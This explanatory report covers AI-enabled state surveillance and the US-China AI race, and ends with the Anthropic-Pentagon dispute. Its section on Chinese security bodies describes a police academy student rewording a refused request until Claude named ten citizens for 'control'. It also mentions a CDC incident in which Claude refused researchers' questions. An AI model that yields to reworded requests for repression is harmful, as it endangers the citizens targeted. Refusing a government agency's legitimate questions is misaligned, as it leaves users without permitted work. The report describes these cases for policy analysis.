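# AI repression at home and distrust between the United States and China: how each shapes the AI race

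## What is the worry, and how does it connect repression to a race?

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence, and each distrusts what the other would do with it. Much of the American distrust comes from how the Chinese government treats its own people. It already watches and censors them, and could do both far more thoroughly with powerful AI. Many Americans conclude that the United States has to build that AI first.

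In its policy paper *2028*, published on May 14, 2026, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, warns that governments will soon be able to use AI to repress citizens "at unprecedented scale". Authoritarian rulers have so far needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and Anthropic expects AI to remove that need. The company concludes that democracies must lead in AI and that Washington should tighten its limits on China's access to chips.

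The argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It also draws on the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody has built superintelligence yet. US officials in late 2026 also use "super intelligence" or "SI" loosely to mean AI in general.

### From repression to racing

Three claims sit inside the argument, and people who make it seldom pause between them.

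- The repression claim: a state with powerful AI would use it against its own citizens.
- The bad-faith claim: such a state would not keep an agreement to limit AI.
- The race claim: its rival must therefore build AI as fast as it can.

A government could use AI to repress its citizens and still keep an agreement to limit AI. Suppose it runs every message its citizens send through a language model and arrests people based on the results. It then signs an agreement with a rival that neither will train a model above a certain size. It may keep the agreement because its existing models are good enough for reading mail, and because it may fear that larger ones would threaten its hold on power. That fear is plausible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whose view appears in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, thinks Beijing worries less about AI as a threat to humanity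 than about someone using it to start a mass movement that topples the Communist Party.

Now suppose the government cheats and trains the larger model in secret, so the bad-faith claim is also true. Whether the rival should have been racing all along still depends on facts unrelated to the government's character, such as how far ahead the rival was and how fast the government can advance alone. For example, a rival that started a year ahead and lost half a year of that lead to the cheating would still be ahead.

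David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, cited distrust of China as a reason to race on Fox News in September 2026. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, and so the US should not "hand the whole ball game to China", according to the Associated Press in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). The remark combines two different problems. Distrust is a judgement about a government's intentions, but being unable to check what it does would be a problem for an agreement even with a partner who meant well.

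Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shares the fear of Beijing but still argues for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's view that democracies can slow down by as much as their companies lead China's, but that beyond that point Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. This limit assumes no cooperation from Beijing, so a lead leaves democracies some room for restraint even if China does not slow down.

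Another weakness in the argument is that an American lead does not take AI away from the Chinese police. In *China's AI runs on American chips*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours advises anyone worried about today's best American AI to expect the same abilities from China about six months later. For people living under the Chinese government, an American victory might therefore only delay the same surveillance tools by half a year. Anthropic would reply that whoever leads shapes the rules for everyone, and that a Chinese lead would strengthen repression around the world. That is a serious reason for concern about third countries, but it does less to show that an American lead would help people in China.

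### Suspicion in both directions

Beijing's suspicion starts with how Washington treats Chinese companies, and Chinese officials say little about how it might treat Americans. They accuse the US of suppressing those companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", the Associated Press reported. Chinese leaders also see talk of new safety rules as an attempt to slow their country down, according to The Week. Some American politicians suspect that such talk could slow the US instead. Kat Cammack, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, wrote that Beijing would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down". People in both capitals can therefore see a proposal for restraint as a trick by the other side.

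A government that has powerful AI gives its own citizens reason to fear it, as well as foreign rivals, and its citizens are easier to reach. Anthropic's point about human enforcers isn't specific to China, since an elected government that wanted to overpower its opponents would also need fewer officials and soldiers willing to help. An American can therefore believe the repression claim about Washington as well as Beijing. For someone who does, the race claim has a drawback that its advocates rarely consider, because a faster American programme gives the American state stronger tools.

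### Who builds frontier AI, and from what

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in the United States, and Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among the three. Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI also build their own models.

China's list of leading developers is longer. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) came out of Tsinghua University, and Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are far larger companies with their own model families. Meituan, a food delivery company, released a strong model in June 2026 that it trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul considers this spread a strength, because China stays near the frontier even if one or two firms fail. It would also complicate any agreement, since inspectors would have to watch dozens of developers.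 But according to 80,000 Hours, the six leading Chinese firms together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Most American frontier models are proprietary, so customers can use them only through the maker's own service or its partners. Chinese companies have more often released open-weight models. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model privately and alter it. This makes the models cheap and popular, including in the United States. Users can also remove whatever safeguards the maker put in, and the maker cannot cut off a police force or a criminal who misuses the model. Anthropic points out that Chinese labs have lately begun to keep some of their best models proprietary.

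Both countries need compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run AI models. According to 80,000 Hours, US companies have roughly 16 times as much compute as Chinese companies, and the US makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. One cause is export controls, the American and allied rules that limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only one that builds the most advanced of those machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to Chinese buyers.

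Chinese companies still get access to American chips despite the controls. Smugglers relabel chips, and in 2026 Chinese firms bought more than a million gaming and design cards that fall just under the legal limits. The biggest channel is renting, because the rules long restricted selling a chip to a Chinese company but let the company rent the same chip in a data centre in Malaysia. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Washington has since tightened the rental rules. Z.ai reportedly delayed its releases as a result, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

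Chinese developers can also make up for missing chips through distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers and, where it can get them, the reasoning. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in about three months. On September 8, 2026, the FBI and two other US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "malicious and targeted" distillation, as The Korea Times reported in *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress came from distillation.

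### The gap in late 2026

The usual measure of China's lag in AI is how long ago the best American models scored what the best Chinese model scores now. The research institute Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index, found that every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

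Estimates for 2026 are similar. In May the US government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind. In August NDTV reported a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. ChinaTalk's late-2026 analysis, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, puts the gap at six to seven months. That is probably the best single figure, though it is based on public release dates. American labs often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly, so the analysis estimates that the real American lead is about two months longer.

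The gap narrowed into the summer and has probably widened since. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July but fell to ninth by mid-September as new American models came out. In September Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier. At the end of November Tom's Hardware reported that the gap might grow to nine months because of the tighter rental rules and new defences against distillation.

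The gap between Chinese and American models varies more when measured in test scores than in months. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence calculation based on a test called LiveBench, on which DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 in September and Anthropic's scored 83.4. On the Artificial Analysis index in late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65, which puts the Chinese model 28% lower. The tests differ, and new American models came out between the two dates. Neither percentage can be converted into months, so a headline about a 3% gap is not evidence that China is about to catch up.

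The gap also varies by skill. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It got to step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test of breaking into browser software, the American models gained full control in about half of 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none. Yet Kimi K3 completed the network attack once in ten attempts, which is enough to matter to a small company with weak defences. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that by the autumn Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had matched the hacking skills that closed models had shown six to seven months before.

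For the race claim, today's gap between the two countries matters less than the gap that would remain if the United States slowed down. The post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) makes this point and separates the abilities China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those it derives from the United States. If much of China's progress comes from the United States, an American slowdown would slow China too.

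The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has tried to estimate how much distillation has shortened the American lead, and ChinaTalk explains the reasoning. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, a 16-fold compute advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The observed lead is about half that, and the institute attributes the difference of some 6.5 months to distillation. Each step up in capability requires multiplying compute, so the lead can be counted in doublings. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, each of which accounts for a little over three months. Distillation is therefore equivalent to two doublings, or a fourfold increase in China's chips. By the same rule, American labs that gave up half their compute would lose only about three months of their lead. The estimate rests on thin evidence, chiefly DeepSeek's own distillation experiments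 from early 2025, and the true figure could be some way above or below it.

If this is roughly right, the US has more room to slow down than Sacks suggests. If American labs held each new model back for an extra six months before release, Chinese labs would have to wait six months longer for new models to copy, and the balance between the two countries might hardly change. Limits on the labs' compute would set the US back more, though ChinaTalk still thinks it would probably keep a lead.

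Qian heard several people in Washington say that the US should get further ahead first and would then be comfortable with pacing. None of them had a clear answer when asked how far ahead it should be. If someone cannot name a sufficient lead, their position does not really depend on the size of the gap, and measuring the gap better is unlikely to change their mind.

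## How does AI help a state control its own people, and what does China's record show?

Chinese police forces have been buying AI since at least 2013, so there is already some evidence about whether a state with powerful AI would use it against its own citizens. The evidence consists of leaked files, purchase contracts, reports by American AI companies on users they banned, and one large statistical study. It leaves little doubt that China practises domestic misuse, meaning a state's use of AI to watch, censor, punish or overpower its own citizens. It is harder to establish how much AI adds to what the police could already do.

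### From collecting data to making an arrest

To stop dissent, a state has to collect data about people, identify who the data describes, link each person's records, predict who may cause trouble, and then act.

States used to spy on their people by opening letters, tapping telephones and paying informers, and secret police forces collected far more than they had staff to read or listen to. Cameras and internet filters made collection much easier. China's Sharp Eyes programme extended police camera networks into small towns and villages. Geedge Networks, which sells a commercial version of the national internet filter known as the Great Firewall, built separate provincial filters in Xinjiang, Jiangsu and Fujian. These filters monitor traffic in real time and block tools for getting round censorship, according to *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System*, from the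 advocacy group Human Rights in China. AI lets the state use all this material, because software can monitor every camera and a language model can read every message.

Language models can also write the software that collects surveillance data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report on users the company had banned, describes one consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks.

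Face recognition compares every face on a recording with a database of identity photographs, which is faster than having an officer recognise each one. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) draws on thousands of police contracts for such systems. In one, signed in August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province required a system that covered at least 30 million people. Police can also run the search long after an event, so the state doesn't need many officers on the street at the time. *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (Global Voices, 2026) describes a Russian pensioner who was identified from surveillance footage and given three years of restricted freedom for writing "No to War" on buildings. Language models help identify people online. A Chinese operation used Claude to match accounts on different platforms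 to the same person.

Chinese police have wanted to link their records for decades. Schwarck (2017), in *Behind the Golden Shield*, describes a nationwide network intended to connect surveillance equipment with the personal information in public records. But the provinces kept separate databases, and netaskari's *Smart policing with Chinese characteristics* recounts how a "smart policing" drive in 2017 pushed them to digitise and merge these. The system is still fragmented. Rinaldi and Mei (2026), in the RAND study *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, find that Xi Jinping has centralised authority over internal security without unifying the bureaucracy that carries it out. They regard AI as a way to work around this fragmentation.

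Language models suit that job because they can combine records in different formats. They can read an officer's notes, a chat log and a hotel register and write one profile from all three, whereas an older database could join two files only if both had, say, an identity number in the right field. Geedge's leaked files describe a system of this kind, which combines internet traffic, location data and social connections into one profile of each citizen.

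China's best-documented system for identifying suspects from records is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police database in Xinjiang, the region where most of China's Uyghurs live. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. The platform had apparently flagged them, and officials then evaluated them and sent them to "political education" camps. Human Rights Watch calls the selection arbitrary. This happened before modern language models existed, so a state doesn't need frontier AI to repress people on a very large scale.

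Geedge's researchers were exploring how language models could build behavioural profiles of people the researchers deemed "harmful" and predict what those people would do next and with whom. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) describes this work, drawing on company minutes and progress reports that leaked in September 2025. OODA Loop's *China Explores AI To Predict Potential Dissenters*, which summarises a New York Times report on the leak, describes the aim as finding people who could pose "political risks". *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (China Media Project, February 2026) found similar plans in the patents of Chinese companies and state institutions. Their systems would feed data from street cameras, noise sensors, social media posts and social workers' reports into models that warn the police of trouble.

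Patents and research minutes are good evidence of what people intend to build, but much weaker evidence that any Chinese police force has a working score of each citizen's political risk. Benson and Goldstein write that the system's present capabilities are unclear and its accuracy may be worse than its designers hope. The newest Geedge files date from 2024, when the researchers complained of "GPU limitations" and fell back on knowledge graphs, an older kind of database that stores facts as links between people, places and things. Benson and Goldstein, who want stricter export controls, treat this shortage as a sign that the controls were working.

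AI has changed enforcement least. In Aksu, officials still reviewed the people the platform had flagged, and officers had to bring them in. But software can delete a post on its own, and *The party's AI* (Australian Strategic Policy Institute, 2025) describes how police, prosecutors, courts and prisons use AI.

### What Chinese security bodies did with American models

OpenAI and Anthropic can read what their users type, which gives them an unusually direct view of how officials work. OpenAI described its main Chinese cases in *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) and *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in the September 2026 report. The targets in these cases include both people inside China and people beyond the reach of its police.

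| Disclosed | User | People inside China | People abroad or in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, OpenAI | Someone probably linked to a government body | "High-risk" travellers with Uyghur connections | None described |
| October 2025, OpenAI | Designer of a social media "probe", said to be for a government client | None described | Users of X, Facebook, Reddit and other platforms |
| February 2026, OpenAI | Someone associated with Chinese law enforcement | Government critics, including a woman arrested over a pro-Taiwan post | Dissidents in the United States and elsewhere; the Japanese prime minister |
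| September 2026, Anthropic | A city's cyber police and a police academy student | Petitioners, rights defenders and ten private citizens | A dissident's account on X |
| September 2026, Anthropic | A local state security bureau | Likely petitioners and rights defenders | Marchers in Vancouver, Uyghur groups in Turkey |
| September 2026, Anthropic | A contractor writing briefings for officials | Dissidents | Dissidents, politicians in Taiwan |
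| September 2026, Anthropic | A religious affairs intelligence desk | None described | Catholic cardinals, Tibetan exiles, Falun Gong, Taiwan's Presbyterians |
| September 2026, Anthropic | A probable contractor for state security | Relatives in Xinjiang, as leverage | Uyghurs in Syria, Uyghur journalists |

The police academy student is the most telling case of domestic misuse. Claude refused to write the student's weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Party's term for suppressing unrest, but complied after the student reworded the request. It named ten private citizens for "control" and grouped them by the measures to be used, such as stopping them before they could file a petition, summoning them for coercive questioning, and watching their movements and communications. The cyber police unit automated more of its work, using Claude's coding tool to query a government surveillance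 database and send superiors daily reports on politically sensitive incidents.

The travel case is weaker evidence because the user asked ChatGPT only for a written proposal. The proposed tool would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of journeys by "high-risk" people. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone built the tool.

In the February 2026 case, the user asked ChatGPT to edit reports on what Chinese police call "cyber special operations", campaigns to silence critics. According to one report, 300 operators worked on these campaigns in a single province. Some of their methods were old, such as making false accusations to a critic's employer or landlord, or hanging hostile posters near a family's home. The operations used AI for monitoring, profiling and translation, and the teams in that province reported experimenting with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5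 on their own computers. Some dissidents lost followers or stopped posting, according to the user, but videos in a campaign against the Japanese prime minister drew single-digit audiences.

The companies' cases probably overstate the share of Chinese surveillance that targets people abroad, because neither company offers its models in China. An officer who wants to read domestic posts can use Chinese models, and OpenAI and Anthropic would never see that work. OpenAI calls its October 2025 cases a limited snapshot. Both companies also have a political interest in the subject, since each presents its own success as a safeguard against authoritarian AI, but their reports are detailed enough that they are unlikely to be entirely made up.

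Anthropic and OpenAI both describe AI as improving existing surveillance rather than transforming it. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI is making surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. In an October 2025 CNN interview carried by KRDO, Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations, said Chinese officials had been watching their population long before they heard of AI and now hoped to "get a little bit better".

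### Beijing's account

Chinese officials reject most of this. They call the Xinjiang camps vocational training centres and deny the American charge of genocide there (The Washington Times, 2025). In November 2025, when Anthropic accused Chinese state hackers of using Claude, the foreign ministry said the company had no evidence (Washington Examiner, *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*). In September 2026, Hong Kong announced an "AI City Brain" to analyse data from across its government in real time. A senior official said the system was not meant for watching individuals, but HRIC's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) notes that the plan includes law-enforcement tools.

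*PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) summarises a warning from China's Ministry of State Security that AI can produce persuasive, human-sounding argument on an industrial scale, which could threaten the Communist Party's hold on government. By that reasoning, a system that finds and removes political speech is a defence against attack. Officials can then describe monitoring as a public safety measure without denying that it is political, because they count the Party's rule as part of public safety.

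China regulates face recognition, and its rules are fairly strict with businesses. Under measures that took effect on June 1, 2025, a face scan requires a specific purpose, a real need and, in most cases, the person's consent. A business may not make the scan the only way to prove identity if another method would work. The measures ban the equipment from hotel rooms, changing rooms and public toilets, and an organisation that stores the faces of 100,000 people must register with the authorities. In streets and squares, however, the equipment need only be necessary for public security. A shop can easily fail that test, but the rules do little to protect citizens from police who say they need the cameras.

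### The enforcers who might refuse

Rulers have always needed soldiers, police, jailers, censors and informers to carry out repression, and any of them may refuse an order, carry it out slowly, warn the victim or tell the world. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded the Chinese army's 38th Group Army, refused to lead troops into Beijing against protesters. A military court imprisoned Xu, and other commanders carried out the order. One refusal seldom stops a government, but a ruler who fears thousands of refusals has to keep the enforcers content and avoid orders they would find intolerable. If machines did the enforcers' work, the ruler could ignore the enforcers' objections. This is the reasoning behind Anthropic's warning that AI could remove the need for people to carry out repression.

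The evidence so far concerns the people who carry out surveillance. Anthropic reports that a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs has shrunk from many teams of analysts to one office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Beraja and colleagues similarly found that local police departments hired significantly fewer people a year after buying face recognition, and that more of the new recruits went to desk jobs and fewer to patrols. But silencing people online still takes plenty of labour, as the 300 operators in one province show.

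Machines have hardly begun to replace the people who use force. In *The Xinjiang Police Files*, Zenz describes leaked security instructions for special police units with military weapons to guard the camps. Robots with cameras already patrol a park in Beijing, but they only watch. A state would need machines that can detain and shoot people before it could stop relying on humans who might refuse orders, as General Xu Qinxian did in 1989 when he was told to lead troops against protesters in Beijing.

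AI could still weaken the human check in two ways. With fewer analysts, there are fewer people who might leak, and much of what outsiders know about Xinjiang comes from leaks. AI could also detect opposition early, which reduces the force a government needs. To stop a crowd of a hundred thousand, a government may have to give the army an order that some officers will refuse. If it finds ten organisers a month earlier, it needs only a few policemen doing what feels to them like routine work. AI could therefore help a ruler avoid depending on soldiers who might refuse, long before robots could replace them.

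An AI model can refuse requests, which in principle could replace some of the lost human check. Claude turned down requests for covert interrogation in the Syrian operation. OpenAI reported in its *June 2026 Threat Report* that its models refused to write personal attacks on the exiled dissident Li Ying. In practice, users get around refusals. The police academy student only had to reword a request, and the campaign against the Japanese prime minister went ahead after ChatGPT declined to plan it. Klein said some users had moved to open models after Anthropic's safeguards or bans hindered them.

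### Does it keep people off the streets?

*AI-tocracy*, by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, is the most careful attempt to measure whether AI helps the Chinese government control unrest. They examined whether local police buy face recognition after unrest and whether those purchases reduce later unrest.

The researchers took 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. They also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 Chinese face-recognition firms, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security bodies. They compared prefectures, which are districts around a city, in each quarter of the year.

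For the first question, they compared each prefecture with itself over time and allowed for changes that affected the whole country. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, security purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases barely moved before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. But something else, such as a factory closure or a new mayor, may have caused both the protests and the purchases. So they also looked only at variation in unrest that they could predict from local weather, at times when unrest was occurring elsewhere in China. Weather can affect a protest, but there is no obvious reason it would lead police to buy software. With this method, the estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest.

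The second question is harder because the places that buy the most AI are also the places with the most unrest. A simple comparison could make face recognition look as if it caused protests. The authors therefore asked whether weather that favours unrest had less effect where the police already owned more AI. In simplified form they estimated:

unrest = a × (AI owned) + b × (favourable weather) + c × (AI owned × favourable weather)

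Here b is the effect of favourable weather in a prefecture with an average stock of AI, and c is how much that effect changes when the stock is one standard deviation larger. In the basic version b is 0.92 and c is −0.23, so the extra AI reduces the weather's effect by a quarter, to 0.69. With a larger joint stock of AI and cameras, the effect falls by at least half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, which suggests that the police need software to use the pictures.

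The authors also tested other explanations. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools did not significantly reduce unrest, so the result is unlikely to come simply from local governments being modern or well run. Past unrest did not explain it either. But given the published margin of error, the true reduction from AI alone could be anything from almost nothing to about half. The measure of unrest also depends on news reports, and police with better technology might be better at keeping protests out of the news. The authors reply that China has generally not censored reports of local unrest and that the result looks similar for more and less sensitive kinds of event.

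They also found that repression helped the AI industry. Two years after a firm won its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, some of them for commercial customers. Such firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. The study covers face recognition up to 2020, so it does not show that police money helps the companies that now build China's language models.

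The results suggest that face recognition made some protests less likely where the police had bought a lot of it, but the researchers do not think that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

### Built-in weaknesses

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Journal of Democracy, April 2026), Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can chill speech and help find opponents, but they doubt that a state can use it to predict and prevent dissent across a whole population. Any system that deals in probabilities needs a threshold above which it labels a person risky. If the threshold is low, the police detain many harmless people and provoke anger. If it is high, they miss real opponents. They call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argue that no amount of data or engineering will remove it.

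The dilemma is severe because serious opponents are rare. Suppose a city of ten million people contains 1,000 who will organise protests, and a model flags 90% of them and only 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 organisers and about 100,000 harmless people, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. Even if a better model wrongly flagged only 0.1%, it would still flag about 11 harmless people for every organiser it flagged.

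In China, Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the threshold to swing back and forth. Local officials must meet targets for stability, so they tighten control around sensitive moments. If the public reacts, Beijing loosens it. Their main example is the end of the "zero covid" policy. People across China protested against lockdowns in November 2022, many holding blank sheets of paper, and Beijing eased the restrictions on December 7. The example shows that Beijing can retreat when control goes too far, but it is weak evidence about AI because the lockdowns covered whole neighbourhoods and did not depend on a prediction about each resident.

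The dilemma also constrains a government only if it suffers for its mistakes. In Xinjiang the state detained enormous numbers of people, and the anger of a small minority did not force it to stop. Mistakes also matter less to the government when the penalty is mild. An officer who telephones 100,000 harmless people and advises them to stay at home on Saturday may annoy them, but will also frighten some of the 900. Benson and Goldstein similarly argue that even inaccurate predictions can spread fear through ordinary life.

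This is why the argument is compatible with the findings of Beraja and colleagues. They studied a tool for identifying people, and an officer can check a match by comparing two photographs. A prediction of dissent is much harder to check, because if the police detain someone who then doesn't protest, they cannot tell whether they prevented a protest or arrested a bystander.

Some of these weaknesses will soon disappear as models improve. Lopez (2026), in *The Role of AI in Enforcing China's Ethnic Unity Law*, tested models in Kazakh and Mongolian and found that they would still write hate speech on request, though a law in force since the summer demands strict policing of such material. Lopez concludes that AI cannot yet police minority languages as well as the law requires. But the cause is a shortage of training data, and the Chinese state is building datasets to fill the gap. Geedge's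 shortage of chips may already matter less, because DeepSeek-R1, which police teams have tried, is a cheap and capable model released after the period the leaked files cover.

The ways people evade surveillance, such as wearing masks, using coded words and moving from public posts to private chats, will become less reliable. A good language model can work out coded words from context, and a state that intercepts private chats can read those too. But no model can recover an opinion that somebody has stopped expressing to anyone. Fear that keeps people quiet therefore deprives the government of warning of discontent, and better surveillance may make this worse.

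Prediction errors will shrink but not disappear. Whether someone joins a protest next month depends partly on events that haven't happened yet, such as a factory fire or a death in custody, so police can't predict it from the person's file alone. Police also learn little from their mistakes, because once they arrest someone, they can't find out what that person would have done.

Of the weaknesses in AI-assisted state control, better models do least to fix the bureaucracy. Since March 2022 large Chinese platforms have had to register their recommendation algorithms with the state and report changes, so Beijing can watch the algorithms' settings as well as their results. But it still depends for much of its data on local officials, who gain from making their districts look calm. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that this gives officials strong reasons to manipulate the figures Beijing uses to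 judge them. Beijing could catch some of this by comparing local reports with camera footage and phone records. However, local police run many of the cameras, and an official whose promotion depends on a quiet district has as much reason to hide a protest from an AI system as from an inspector.

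## Could the US government use AI against its own citizens?

The US government could use AI against Americans, and federal law already permits some of the surveillance it would need. Immigration officers use tools similar to those the Chinese police use. There is much less evidence that American agencies use AI to suppress political opposition, and Americans can fight back in ways that Chinese citizens cannot. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested some of those defences in 2026.

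### The dispute over "any lawful use"

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons kill without human control. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see what the military asked Claude to do.

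In autumn 2025, Pentagon officials asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo requiring every Pentagon contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for either use.

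Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since labeling Anthropic a risk implied that it endangered national security, while forcing it to supply Claude implied that it was essential to national security.

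Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told all military contractors to end any commercial activity with it. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Pentagon instructions from 2012 had described such risks as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups. Yet on March 4 Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

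Anthropic sued on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's orders while the case continued. According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026), Lin wrote that nothing in the law supported the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a saboteur for disagreeing with it.

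In a final ruling on August 27, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo, which Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. In it he complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon also changed its argument. In mid-March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from updates to the model.

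The ruling was limited. Lin said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. EFF, a digital rights group, supported Anthropic in court. Its *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) points out that Lin protected the company's right to criticise the government, but did not decide whether the company's choices about how people may use its technology are also protected speech.

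### The second case

Lin's ruling covered only one of the two laws Hegseth had used. Challenges under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. On September 25 that court ruled two to one against Anthropic.

| | Law from 2010 (section 3252) | Law from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
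| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Position in late November 2026 | Designation blocked | Designation in force, request for rehearing pending |

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law still applied. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training and could therefore limit what the military does with it. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for deceptive sabotage, not for a supplier that openly states its limits. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic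 would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts also read the evidence differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the majority relied partly on an incident in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. Lin had looked at what seems to be the same incident, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial Claude and Anthropic had worked with officials to fix the problem. The majority also cited an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about a military operation. Lin noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before any punishment, that Anthropic did not object to that use.

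On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to agree to it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

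### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon has a serious argument from democracy, since Americans elect the president and Congress but not Amodei. A contractor that forbids something the law allows the military to do is putting its own judgement above that of elected officials, and next time it might forbid something the country badly needs. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. No commander would want to depend on phoning a contractor for permission. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

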